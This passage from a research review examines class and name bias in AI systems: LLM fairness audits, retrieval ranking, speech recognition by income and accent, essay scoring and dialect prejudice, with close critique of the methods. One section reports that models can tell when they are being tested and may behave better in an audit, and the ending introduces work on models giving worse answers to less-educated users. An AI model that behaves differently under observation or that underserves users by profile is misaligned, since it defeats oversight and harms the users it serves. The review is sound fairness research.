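A large recent audit, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), also found little effect. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, two with published parameters (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding which patients are most urgent), and tested every profile with 40 names. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four people at a time.

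Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons before collecting the data. They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's, in every combination of the three areas and three formats. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, and an equivalence test ruled out an advantage of more than 0.084 points. Another equivalence test ruled out a penalty of more than 0.052 places when models ranked job applicants, but it relied on extra data that Vohra and Ravikiran chose to collect after seeing the first results. The rankings for lending and triage were less precise, so a penalty of that size remains possible there.

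They also tested whether their method could find a bias by planting artificial differences in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less.

The profiles came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), whose own tests of four models did find a small effect in hiring. Names typical of white men scored lowest in all four hiring results that remained statistically significant after correction. The effect was between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations of a model's variation across repeated answers to the same request.

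In medicine, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared patients in 24 configurations of 17 models, and none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Pain ratings were equivalent within one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results were less certain, and a smaller study in the same paper couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on the configuration, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

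These audits offer indirect evidence about class. Americans tend to assume that people with Black names are poorer, and Morla and colleagues found that the class suggested by the names they used correlated with race. If the models penalised applicants who seemed poor, applicants with Black names should have scored lower. They didn't, but a preference for Black applicants could have offset such a penalty.

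Comparing these results with those from 2024 doesn't show whether models have become fairer, because the newer profiles contain more evidence and the models, names and questions all differ.

### How the design of an audit affects its result

In an earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk found that the same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for this reversal in hiring, lending and triage and didn't find it. But they allowed the models to rank applicants equally, so the reversal could still occur when a model has to put one person first.

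Yes-or-no questions can also hide differences in how a model rates candidates. If a model scores Kayleigh's letter 74 and the same letter from Charlotte 76, both pass a threshold of 70 and the audit finds no bias. An employer who interviews only the ten highest scorers might still invite Charlotte and not Kayleigh. *Can AI Judge You?* found that binary decisions often stayed the same even when a CV's qualifications changed in relevant ways, so an unchanged decision is weak evidence that a name had no effect.

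The five models always gave equal rankings to otherwise identical applications shown side by side, whether the applications differed in the applicant's race or only in a trivial detail, such as a hobby. This comparison was useless for detecting a preference, so Vohra and Ravikiran used applications of different quality for their main ranking test. They rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position on the list. No single request looked like a test of race, but the average over many requests could still reveal a preference.

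Rotating the positions mattered because models favoured the first person listed. The advantage of being listed first was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. The data can't establish which effect is truly larger, but if an audit always listed Charlotte first, this preference could easily look like class bias.

Models can often detect that they are being tested, so they may behave better in an audit than in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. The table shows how often the models identified them as a test of fairness or bias.

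| Type of request | Choosing from a list | In their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names of different races | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names of different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, no difference in race | 74% | 5% |

The list of possible answers evidently led the models to label requests as fairness tests, since they chose that option in 74% of cases with no racial comparison. The answers they gave in their own words are probably a better guide to whether they identified a test, and by that measure the disguise worked. But the experiment can't show whether identifying a test changes a model's decisions, because the requests that the models identified as tests were also the ones with identical applications, where equal rankings would be expected anyway.

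Researchers can also create the appearance of bias by accident. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. This happened because a scheduling mistake had put Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01.

Morla and colleagues describe another mistake, from their own early draft. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers, and the draft did not account for this. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same request, found the first about 2.4 times as large, and treated this as substantial bias. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected gaps are 2.53σ and 1.13σ, so the ratio would be about 2.25 with no bias at all. A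 class audit that compared the best and worst of 20 surnames would exaggerate bias even more, unless it measured that gap against the one between the best and worst of 20 runs under the same name.

### When the model is told a person's class

Stating someone's class openly can have the opposite effect of what a stereotype would suggest. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small models decide on applications to 60 American colleges. They invented 30,000 applicants whose grades, test scores and activities varied with family income roughly as they do in reality. The profiles gave four signs of class: whether the applicant qualified for a fee waiver (available to poorer families), whether they would be the first in their family to attend college, their ZIP code and their type of school.

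Three of the models produced usable estimates, while Llama 3.1 rejected almost everyone. With academic performance held constant, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.86 to 5.87 when the prompt didn't give the college's exact acceptance rate. Being the first in the family to attend college had a similar effect. When the prompt did give the rate, Gemma admitted 27% of top-performing applicants from the lowest class group at the most selective colleges, more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the highest group.

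The less direct signs slightly favoured better-off applicants instead. Each step up a five-point scale of ZIP code income raised an applicant's odds of admission by 3–8%, and attending a private school also helped a little. A class-coded name is also an indirect sign, more like a ZIP code than a fee waiver, so the fee-waiver results do not show that a model would favour Kayleigh.

The study's abstract reports that requiring models to explain their decisions amplifies their preference for poorer applicants, but its main analysis found that this generally reduced the effect of fee waivers and first-generation status. The models' explanations often gave class as a reason for admitting someone with weaker grades. American colleges may legitimately consider hardship, so some preference for poorer applicants is not necessarily an error. But the models also rejected strong applicants with no sign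 of hardship, which the guidelines for considering hardship in admissions don't recommend.

Stated wealth can help people in other settings. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. The models recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for patients labelled high-income than for those labelled low- or middle-income, although the clinical details were the same. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), models rated possible marriages in South Asia using real profiles with a stated caste. Matches within a caste received average ratings up to about 30% higher than matches across castes, and when the distance between castes was equal, the higher-caste candidate usually did better. The prompts asked about social acceptance, so status was part of the question. Caste isn't the same as class,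 but the result suggests that a model's use of status can depend on what it is asked to judge.

### Ten tests of bias that disagree

If stated class helps people in one test and hurts them in another, which models look biased can depend on the test. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of gender bias on ten models, then adapted eight of the tests to age and socioeconomic status.

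In one test, models had to choose between two equal job candidates, one from an elite background and one from a working-class background. They chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. Some of these decisions were repeats of the same question, but the preference is still very strong. When the same models wrote descriptions of people, they still leaned mildly towards class stereotypes. A model could therefore favour a job candidate with a working-class name, such as Kayleigh, but still make a character with that name a cleaner when writing a story.

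Two of the eight tests produced only neutral answers about class. Guey and colleagues used Kendall's W to check whether the other six agreed on which models were most biased. W is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. It was 0.10 (p = 0.82), below the 0.29 that random rankings would exceed only 5% of the time. With so few models and tests, the check could miss weak agreement but not strong agreement.

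The tests might give different results because they are unreliable or because they measure different things. To investigate, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models to the gender tests. The two halves of several tests then gave more consistent results, which suggests that the original models had been too similar to rank reliably. But different tests still gave conflicting results. Most likely, choosing between two people and describing one are different behaviours, and a model can be biased in one but not the other. An employer can't pick the fairest model for screening applications from its score on a test of stereotypes.

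### Names that reorder search results

Software may use a name before any model makes a decision about the person. A recruiter might search a database of thousands of profiles for an experienced accountant and read only the first page of results. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied how names affect such a search, using a retrieval model called ColBERTv2. It turns every token in the query and the profile into a vector and calculates

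score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ).

For each query token, the program finds the profile token whose vector matches it best, then adds up the scores of these matches. The query doesn't contain the candidate's name, but the name can still change the total because each token's vector depends on the words around it. Replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" slightly changes the vectors for "experienced" and "professional" in the same profile. In an ordinary keyword search, a name that isn't in the query has no effect on the score.

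Kong created groups of candidates with different qualifications and gave everyone in a group the same name. Replacing that name with another changed the model's ranking of the candidates, even though their qualifications stayed the same.

| Candidates in the group | Different candidate in first place | Average change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17.0% of trials | 0.81 places |
| 20 | 25.0% of trials | 1.60 places |
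| 50 | 45.5% of trials | 4.15 places |

Since all the candidates had the same name, these figures measure how unstable the rankings are, not which group gains. The swapped names were associated with Black and white people, not with class. Their social meaning may not explain the changes, because in a separate test, invented words such as "Zephyrox" changed the scores slightly more than real names did, while replacing one number with another changed them much less. Kong also ran ColBERTv2 in a non-standard way, so the exact figures may not apply to working search engines.

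The instability could still harm people. If unusual spellings consistently lowered a profile's score, and working-class parents chose them more often, a candidate named Kayleigh might never appear on the page a recruiter reads. Testing this would require changing the names of candidates within one group, varying spelling and class association separately.

### Should anyone worry about an association that changes nothing?

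One view is that a strong status association is a warning sign, because a model that can tell elite surnames from common ones could favour the elite ones if given a new prompt or a vaguer task. The Chilean study found no consistent advantage for elite surnames when the evidence was detailed, but the older results on bicycles and cars show that a name can matter a lot when a model has nothing else to use. Associations are also easy to measure, so they can help an auditor decide which names to test first.

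The opposing view is that only measured decisions count as evidence about decisions. Of the eight models in the Chilean study, Gemini had the worst associations but practically equal scores, while Llama's associations looked nearly harmless but it had the largest standardised difference in favour of elite surnames. Abdullah X also cites a 2021 study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, who compared hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation between bias in the models' internal representations and bias in their use.

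The second view is more useful to an employer choosing a system. A strong association justifies a closer look, but testing the decisions is still worthwhile when the association is weak, because a name's rarity or spelling can affect a model's decisions even if the model doesn't link the name to any class.

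## How well language systems handle working-class speech and writing

A sociolect affects everything a person says or writes, whereas a name is only a word or two of an application. The study most relevant to David, the bank customer with the garbled transcript, used film and television characters instead of real people. Results for real speakers are less consistent, and the poorest group doesn't always do worst.

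### Class differences in speech

In 1962 the American linguist William Labov tested whether New Yorkers' pronunciation varied with their class. He asked staff at three department stores, the expensive Saks Fifth Avenue, the mid-priced Macy's and the cheap S. Klein, where to find something he knew was on the fourth floor. New Yorkers could pronounce or drop the R in each word of the answer, "fourth floor". At Saks, 62% of the staff pronounced at least some of their Rs, compared with 51% at Macy's and 20% at S. Klein. Labov used the store as a proxy for class, so the study can't show what any one assistant earned.

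Pronouncing Rs is not inherently better than dropping them. Received Pronunciation, the prestigious accent in England, drops the Rs that Saks staff tended to pronounce. A speech recogniser trained mostly on one pronunciation will have more trouble with the other, whichever is more prestigious.

The British sociologist Basil Bernstein argued that classes use language for different purposes. According to *Classist Tools* (Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues, 2024), he thought middle-class parents encourage children to use language for abstract thinking, while working-class parents keep more to the concrete and descriptive. Bernstein also reported that working-class children had smaller vocabularies even after he controlled for general IQ. He later distinguished an elaborated code, in which speakers spell out their meaning for any listener, from a restricted code, in which they rely on what they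 and the listener already share.

Many readers took this to mean that working-class children lacked language, a reading that Bernstein rejected. Labov attacked the idea in a 1969 essay. He described Leon, an eight-year-old from Harlem who gave an adult interviewer little more than one-word answers. When the interviewer returned with crisps and Leon's best friend and sat on the floor, Leon talked freely. His earlier silence was a reaction to the interview and was poor evidence of his command of English.

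An unfamiliar way of expressing the same thought is enough to cause errors, so we can explain why software might fail without settling that dispute.

### What the systems have heard and read

Developers have often trained speech recognisers on recordings of people reading books aloud. Wav2Vec2-large, for example, learned to transcribe from 960 hours of such recordings. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested it on more book readings and on voice commands that Americans had recorded on their phones. The system made about 2 errors per 100 words on the books and 32 on the commands. The phone recordings also differ in sound quality and subject, so the speakers' way of talking can explain only part of the increase. But the result shows that training on one kind of speech can prepare a system poorly for another.

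The text that language models learn from has a similar slant. Wikipedia and digitised books are standard sources, and the people who write them tend to have more education than people who don't. Editors also remove non-standard grammar before publication. The slant is only partial, since training collections usually include web forums too.

A speech recogniser can output a likely phrase even when it doesn't match the audio. In one of Ginjala and colleagues' examples, a speaker with an Indian accent said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 produced the more ordinary "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A recogniser could similarly change David's "we was" to "we were", preserving his meaning but changing his grammar.

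### Word error rate and perplexity

Researchers usually judge a transcript by its word error rate (WER). They line it up with a correct transcript and count the substitutions S, deletions D and insertions I needed to turn one into the other. With N words in the correct transcript,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose David says "I haven't had my pension this week" and the software writes "I have had my pen shin this week". It has substituted "have" for "haven't" and "pen" for "pension", and inserted "shin". That is three errors against seven spoken words, so the word error rate (WER) is 3/7, or about 43%. WER counts all errors equally, whatever their consequences. If the software had got only "haven't" wrong, the WER would be about 14%, but the bank would read the opposite of what David said. WER can also exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words.

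Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = [P(token 1) × P(token 2) × … × P(token N)]^(−1/N),

where each probability takes the earlier tokens into account. Take the invented case of "we were late", with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If it gives "was" a probability of only 1/256 after "we", the perplexity of "we was late" is the cube root of 4,096, or 16. One unexpected word has quadrupled it.

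Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gonen and others, which found that prompts with lower perplexity tend to work better. This is reason to suspect that a model will serve people with unexpected phrasing less well. But high perplexity is not itself bad service, and a direct test would have to compare the answers people get.

### Nineteen films and shows

Cercas Curry and colleagues knew of no suitable large dataset of language from real people whose class was recorded, and collecting one would have raised privacy problems. They instead gathered 95,000 utterances from 19 fictional films and television series, although their breakdown by region and class adds up to only about 83,000. They labelled each title by class, race, gender and region. For example, *The Sopranos* and *Trainspotting* count as lower class, *Sex and the City* as middle to upper, and *The Crown* as upper. *Trailer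 Park Boys* counts as American, although it is set in Nova Scotia.

Cercas Curry and colleagues labelled whole titles because they couldn't reliably identify which character was speaking. Lords and servants in *Downton Abbey* therefore share the label "upper, low". The researchers expect labels for individual characters to strengthen their results, since characters of another class only blur the averages. That reasoning may hold for a show with a few such characters, but not for *Downton Abbey*.

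Three language models read every utterance of at least five tokens, without capitals, numbers or punctuation. The table shows the average perplexity.

| Class label | Mistral-7B | Zephyr-7B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 295 | 416 | 190 |
| Low-middle | 443 | 649 | 265 |
| Middle | 253 | 354 | 178 |
| Middle-upper | 242 | 332 | 165 |
| Upper | 288 | 400 | 191 |
| Upper and low (*Downton Abbey*) | 283 | 385 | 191 |

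The low-middle group has by far the highest perplexity in all three models and the middle-upper group has the lowest, so perplexity doesn't fall steadily as class rises. Perplexity for upper-class characters is almost as high as for lower-class ones in Mistral, and very slightly higher in Llama 2.

Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that the pattern is clearer when the American titles are separated by race, and conclude that lower status leads to higher perplexity. The averages for Black characters fit this conclusion, at 329 for low and 260 for middle-upper. For white characters, they are 275 for low, 343 for low-middle, 229 for middle, 206 for middle-upper and 302 for upper. The upper-class average is higher than the lower-class one, so the conclusion holds only if the upper class is excluded.

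The results for the upper class may be odd because only one American title is labelled both white and upper class, the comedy *Arrested Development*. *Sex and the City* is likewise the only title labelled "white, middle-upper", *Big Little Lies* the only one labelled "white, middle", and *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* the only one labelled "Black, middle-upper". With one title per group, nobody can separate the English of a class from the jokes, plot and scriptwriters of a show.

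A few strange lines can also dominate these averages, so medians would have been more informative. Mistral's average of 295 for the low group has a standard deviation of 690, so the values are very uneven. Nine sentences with a perplexity of 50 and one with 2,500 would also average 295.

The significance tests add less than they seem to. Cercas Curry and colleagues used a one-tailed t-test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and found significantly higher perplexity for the lower groups in several comparisons with Mistral and Zephyr. A t-test assumes independent observations, but lines from one show share characters, settings and writers. If a fraction ρ of the variation lies between shows, n lines from a single show are worth only about

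n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent lines for estimating the average of a class. *Arrested Development* supplied 8,561. If ρ were just 1%, they would be worth about 99. Tests that treated each show as one observation would have had 19 observations for the whole study.

### Subtitles and grammar checkers

To test speech recognition, Cercas Curry and colleagues ran the soundtracks through three systems, Wav2Vec2, XLS-R and Whisper-medium, and compared the transcripts with subtitles from a public website. The timings didn't match, so they joined each episode's text into one string before computing its word error rate. In the American titles, error rates were lower for higher classes and for white casts, most clearly with Wav2Vec2.

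Subtitles are a questionable standard for scoring transcripts. Subtitlers often shorten speech, and may tidy its grammar, so that viewers can keep up. If a character says "I ain't never seen him" and the subtitle is "I've never seen him", a perfect transcript is marked as having two errors. Cercas Curry and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and assumed that the rest was accurate. Even if all the subtitles were accurate, differences between soundtracks would still be a problem, because street scenes and overlapping shouts are harder to transcribe than a conversation in a drawing room.

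They also gave the lines to the four most downloaded grammar correctors on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. All four changed the upper-class lines least on average. The order of the other classes varied, and two of the four correctors changed middle-upper lines more than low ones. Cercas Curry and colleagues see little difference in the size of the changes for most correctors. They rely instead on the number of lines changed, which they say was higher for lower classes. But they describe the chart of this as a count of corrected lines, and low and low-middle titles supplied about 47,000 of the lines in their breakdown, while upper-class titles supplied only about 10,000. If the chart shows raw counts, the lower groups would have many more corrections even if the correctors treated every class alike.

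The individual corrections are better evidence of a problem. One corrector changed "I'm off the skag" in *Trainspotting*, where skag is Scottish slang for heroin, to "I'm off the grid". The new sentence is grammatical but no longer says that the speaker has given up heroin. The same corrector changed "my family are" to "my family is" in *The Crown*, so British usage can cause problems in upper-class speech too.

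Scripted speech may be a reasonable substitute for real speech, since sociolinguists increasingly study television dialogue, and *The Wire* won praise for authentic language and reportedly cast mainly people from Baltimore. However, writers may exaggerate the features that mark a character's class, and they give lower-class characters unusual things to talk about. Cercas Curry and colleagues point out that most of the series about Black Americans on their initial list revolved around the drug trade. A model may predict a conversation about heroin poorly whatever variety of English the speakers use.

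The same doubt applies to a further test, in which a classifier used the frequencies of words and word pairs to predict a line's class label. Its F1 score was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and always guessing the most common class scores about 0.07. This could be because classes use different words, but a classifier could also score well by learning words specific to a show, such as "Tony" in *The Sopranos*. The published paper has the same tables of results as the preprint and adds caveats about telling shows apart and about real speakers. It gives good reason to suspect that these systems work less well for some sociolects, but its design can't establish how much of the difference is due to class.

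### Speakers who reported their income

*Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Fair-Speech collection, for which 593 people in the United States were paid to record about 26,500 voice commands. The speakers also reported their age, gender, ethnicity, first language and income, which the paper lists under "geographic variation". Of these speakers, 335 earned up to $50,000 a year, 217 earned between $50,000 and $100,000, and 41 earned more.

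Ginjala and colleagues ran nine recognisers on these commands. The table gives the WER of six of them by income.

| Recogniser | Low | Medium | Affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 30.9% | 34.4% | 30.5% |
| Whisper-small | 10.6% | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 8.1% | 8.0% | 3.7% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 8.6% | 5.1% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.3% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.2% | 5.7% | 3.4% |

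All nine systems worked best for affluent speakers, but eight worked worst for the middle group rather than the poorest. The exception was Whisper-large-v3, which performed almost equally for the poorest and middle groups. Errors therefore did not rise steadily as income fell.

Which system looks fairest depends on how one measures the gap between groups. Wav2Vec2 has the smallest ratio between the error rates of its worst and best groups, 1.13, because its error rate is high for every group. Qwen3-ASR has a ratio of 1.67, but it serves the poorest speakers better, making about 4 errors per 100 words compared with Wav2Vec2's 31.

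Ginjala and colleagues attribute all such differences to acoustics or the models because, they say, the speakers read identical sentences. But Veliche and colleagues, who made the collection, say they gave people broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and let them make up their own commands. One income group may therefore have asked for songs or friends with names that are harder to recognise.

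Averages over recordings have another weakness. Each person contributed about 45 commands, so one speaker whom a system can't understand produces dozens of bad transcripts. Veliche and colleagues allowed for this in a statistical model of one of their own recognisers. In simplified form, it is

log(expected errors) = log(words spoken) + group effect + speaker effect.

The speaker effect accounts for some people being unusually easy or hard to transcribe, which makes it less likely that a few individuals will create an apparent difference between groups. The estimated word error rate (WER) was 20% higher for the medium group than for the low group, and 28% lower for the affluent group than for the medium group. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between the low and affluent groups was not.

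The three estimates appear inconsistent. A ratio of 1.20 from low to medium and 0.72 from medium to affluent implies about 0.86 from low to affluent, but the paper reports 1.14, which would mean affluent speakers fared worse than poor ones. The last ratio may be inverted, since 1 divided by 1.14 is 0.88. Its confidence interval includes 1 either way, so a difference between the richest and poorest speakers isn't established.

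### Income or race?

Herron, Richard and colleagues reanalysed Fair-Speech with three recognisers in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026). They averaged each speaker's errors, removed outliers and very noisy recordings, and then compared groups that differed in one trait and matched on all the others. The differences by age, gender and income largely disappeared. Only ethnicity still mattered, with more errors for Black speakers and fewer for white ones. Ginjala and colleagues also found that race made a bigger difference than income. In their results, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a word error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

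Herron and colleagues conclude that they can reasonably rule out a broad effect of socioeconomic background. The data seem too thin for that. Four age bands, two genders and seven ethnic groups make 56 combinations, even before first language comes in, and there are only 41 affluent speakers to spread across them. Their own formula for the number of speakers needed per group shows the difficulty. With the usual choices of 95% confidence and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference), it is roughly

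n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers and δ is the difference to detect. They use σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.10, which gives about 35 speakers. The gaps between low and affluent speakers in the table are mostly 1 to 4 percentage points. For a gap of 3 points the formula requires about 390 speakers per group. A more accurate recogniser would probably have a smaller σ and need fewer, but 41 would still be a small group.

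Herron and colleagues note that low-income speakers in Fair-Speech were more likely to have background noise in their recordings. Removing noisy recordings makes sense when testing whether a recogniser can handle working-class pronunciation. But a bank that wants to know whether its poorer customers can use its phone line should keep them, because cheap phones and crowded homes are part of how those customers call. In Ginjala and colleagues' experiments, noise as loud as the speech raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's word error rate on Fair-Speech from 4.7% to 7.4%.

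Fair-Speech also measures income and not sociolect. A plumber may earn more than $100,000 and keep a working-class accent.

### Five British accents

In *Biases and Speech-to-Text Efficacy for British English Varieties*, Hung, Cardoso and colleagues compared British accents by running recordings through Google's speech-to-text service. Ten men, two for each of five varieties, performed the same scripted answers to 15 interview questions. The researchers call a variety marginalised if it has low social status.

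| Variety | Region | Marginalised? | WER, first speaker | WER, second speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban West Yorkshire | North | Yes | 9% | 10% |
| General Northern | North | No | 11% | 18% |
| Received Pronunciation | South | No | 16% | 18% |
| Estuary English | South | Yes | 22% | 12% |
| Multicultural London English | South | Yes | 15% | 31% |

The service did best with the two Yorkshiremen, whose variety has low status, and only moderately well with Received Pronunciation, the "Queen's English". Speaking speed explains part of this. The Yorkshire speakers were the slowest, at an average of 72 milliseconds per speech sound, and the man with the worst transcript was the fastest, at 62.

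The strength of a speaker's accent also seemed to matter. The two speakers of Multicultural London English talked at nearly the same speed, but the one with more accent features had twice the error rate. The two speakers of Estuary English differed in the same way. These comparisons between individual men can't rank the accents, but they suggest what a larger study should measure. They also show the danger of assuming that everyone in a group speaks alike. David's transcript may depend less on his class than on how fast he talks and how strong his accent is.

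### Essay scores and economic disadvantage

Language systems' handling of writing is harder to assess than their handling of speech because a lower score may be correct under the test's rules. The PERSUADE 2.0 collection contains more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Trained raters scored the essays from 1 to 6, and the dataset includes whether each student was economically disadvantaged.

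Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026), in *Content vs. Form*, analysed a large set of persuasive essays by American school students and found that those of higher SES scored 0.67 points more on average. They wanted to know how much of this gap came from what the students argued and how much from how they put it. They had a language model rewrite each essay several times, changing its wording but keeping its arguments and evidence. They also trained two programs to predict human scores, one on essays by higher-SES students and one on essays by lower-SES students. The predicted scores of the rewrites allowed them to split the gap:

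gap = (content of H − content of L) + (style of H − style of L) + (score of L's essays under H's standard − their score under L's own standard).

H stands for the higher group and L for the lower one. The "standards" are the two prediction programs, and the first two terms use H's program.

Content accounted for 69% of the gap (about 0.46 points), style for 26% (0.17 points) and different standards for 5% (0.03 points). Style's share rose from around 25% in grade 6 to over 40% in grade 11.

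The split depends on the rewriting model not changing the arguments. If the model repaired weak reasoning, the method would count some of the content gap as style. The method also assumes that content and style contribute separately to the score, although bad phrasing may make an argument seem weaker to a reader. Still, the small third term suggests that the markers applied similar standards to both groups. Most of the gap existed before the essays were scored, and giving every student a grammar tool would not remove it.

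An automatic scorer trained to reproduce these marks will also reproduce the gap, and it can add errors of its own. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) trained nine scorers on 20,626 PERSUADE essays and tested whether the scorers treated students differently by gender, race, economic status, disability or English-learner status. The scorers showed bias most often by economic status.

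Automated essay scorers trained on answers to the question being marked were more accurate than those trained on answers to other questions, but they more often treated students of different economic status unequally. A school that chose the most accurate scorer might not get the fairest one. Older machine-learning methods with carefully chosen features, such as counts of grammatical errors, did well on both accuracy and fairness when scoring answers to questions they had not been trained on. The nine scorers predate the use of chatbots for marking, so these results may not apply to a teacher who pastes an essay into ChatGPT.

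Evidence on how chatbots mark student writing is older or less direct. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Warr, who gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the student. The scores changed with cues to race, socioeconomic status and educational background, and with the order of requests in a conversation. That model is long out of date, and the cues were in the descriptions, not the writing. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that scoring models can pick up demographic cues from a student's style even without a description of the student. A chatbot could then penalise a working-class phrase both as a fault of style and as a sign of who wrote it.

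### When a model judges the speaker

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested that second kind of penalty. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, and the paper cites research showing that dialect speakers tend to earn less and face disadvantages in hiring. A regional dialect differs from a sociolect, since rich Bavarians may speak Bavarian too. But Germans have long associated dialects with peasants and the countryside, and surveys have found that they see speakers of Saxon, for example, as less educated.

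Bui and colleagues took 350 Wikipedia passages in seven varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated each into standard German, and a native speaker checked and corrected the translations. The researchers then showed pairs of matching passages by "Writer A" and "Writer B", which differed only in variety, to ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In another version of the test, they told the models only that one person writes in a dialect and the other in standard German.

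The models had two kinds of task. In one, they assigned adjectives such as "scholarly" or "illiterate" to the writers. In the other, they wrote short profiles of both and made a recommendation, such as which writer should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers. The score for these decisions was

bias = (stereotypical choices − opposite choices) / all choices.

When GPT-5 Mini read the passages and chose between jobs that need more or less education, it gave the dialect writer the job needing less education about 95 times in 100. Its score was 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no overall tendency.

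Bui and colleagues tested six traits in ten models, using both passages and labels, or 120 combinations for each kind of task. Bias was significant in all but seven combinations in the adjective task and all but three in the decision task. Larger models usually showed a stronger bias than smaller ones from the same family. In the adjective task, most models linked dialect writers with unfriendliness, although Germans tend to consider them friendly. In the decision task, the models followed the human stereotype.

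To test whether the models were mistaking dialect for bad spelling, Bui and colleagues changed about half the words in the standard passages, either with typing errors or by deleting, inserting or swapping words. Except for friendliness, all the models showed more bias against dialect than against the altered text, and for carelessness and rural life the difference was significant in every model. The models were therefore reacting to more than departures from the standard.

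The scores may overstate how strongly the models favour the stereotype, because each task had one job or house for each writer, and a model with a very slight preference could still make the stereotypical choice almost every time. The name audits described earlier found that models often rate otherwise identical applicants equally when allowed to, but the models Bui and colleagues tested did not have that option. The passages are also unusual, because people seldom write in German dialects. Someone who writes an encyclopaedia article in North Frisian is probably better educated than average, so the stereotype is a poor guess about these writers.

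Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than using it. The decisions differed significantly between naming and using the dialect in 52 of 60 comparisons, and naming had the stronger effect in 88% of those. Earlier research on African American English had found the reverse. Models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race but a good deal when it contained dialect. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect, though the experiment didn't test that explanation.

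Because of this kind of bias, more accurate transcripts could put David at a disadvantage. If an employer records his job interview and the recogniser turns "we was" into "we were", the error removes a sign of his class from the transcript. A better recogniser would keep "we was", and a model scoring the transcript might then mark him down for it.

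## How AI assistants serve users of different social class

A person's class can affect what they get from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT in several ways. The assistant may give a working-class user a worse answer than a middle-class user who asks the same question. The two may ask in different ways, so that one gives the assistant more information. One may also have a better assistant, or use it more often.

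Suppose David, the bank customer, asks a chatbot whether his landlord can keep his deposit. He could get a poor answer because the chatbot has a record that he left school at 16, because he left out an important detail, or because he uses a free, weaker model. The answer would look the same to him in each case, but researchers need different evidence to detect each cause.

### The same question with a different biography

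The best-known experiment on unequal answers is now mainly of historical interest, because its models date from 2024. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3. They asked each question with and without a short biography of the user before it, and compared the results. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions.

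The main biographies combined high or low education with native or non-native English. Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate who plays the violin. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and repairs old cars. Dr Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. Alexei is a Russian villager who had little schooling and likes fishing.

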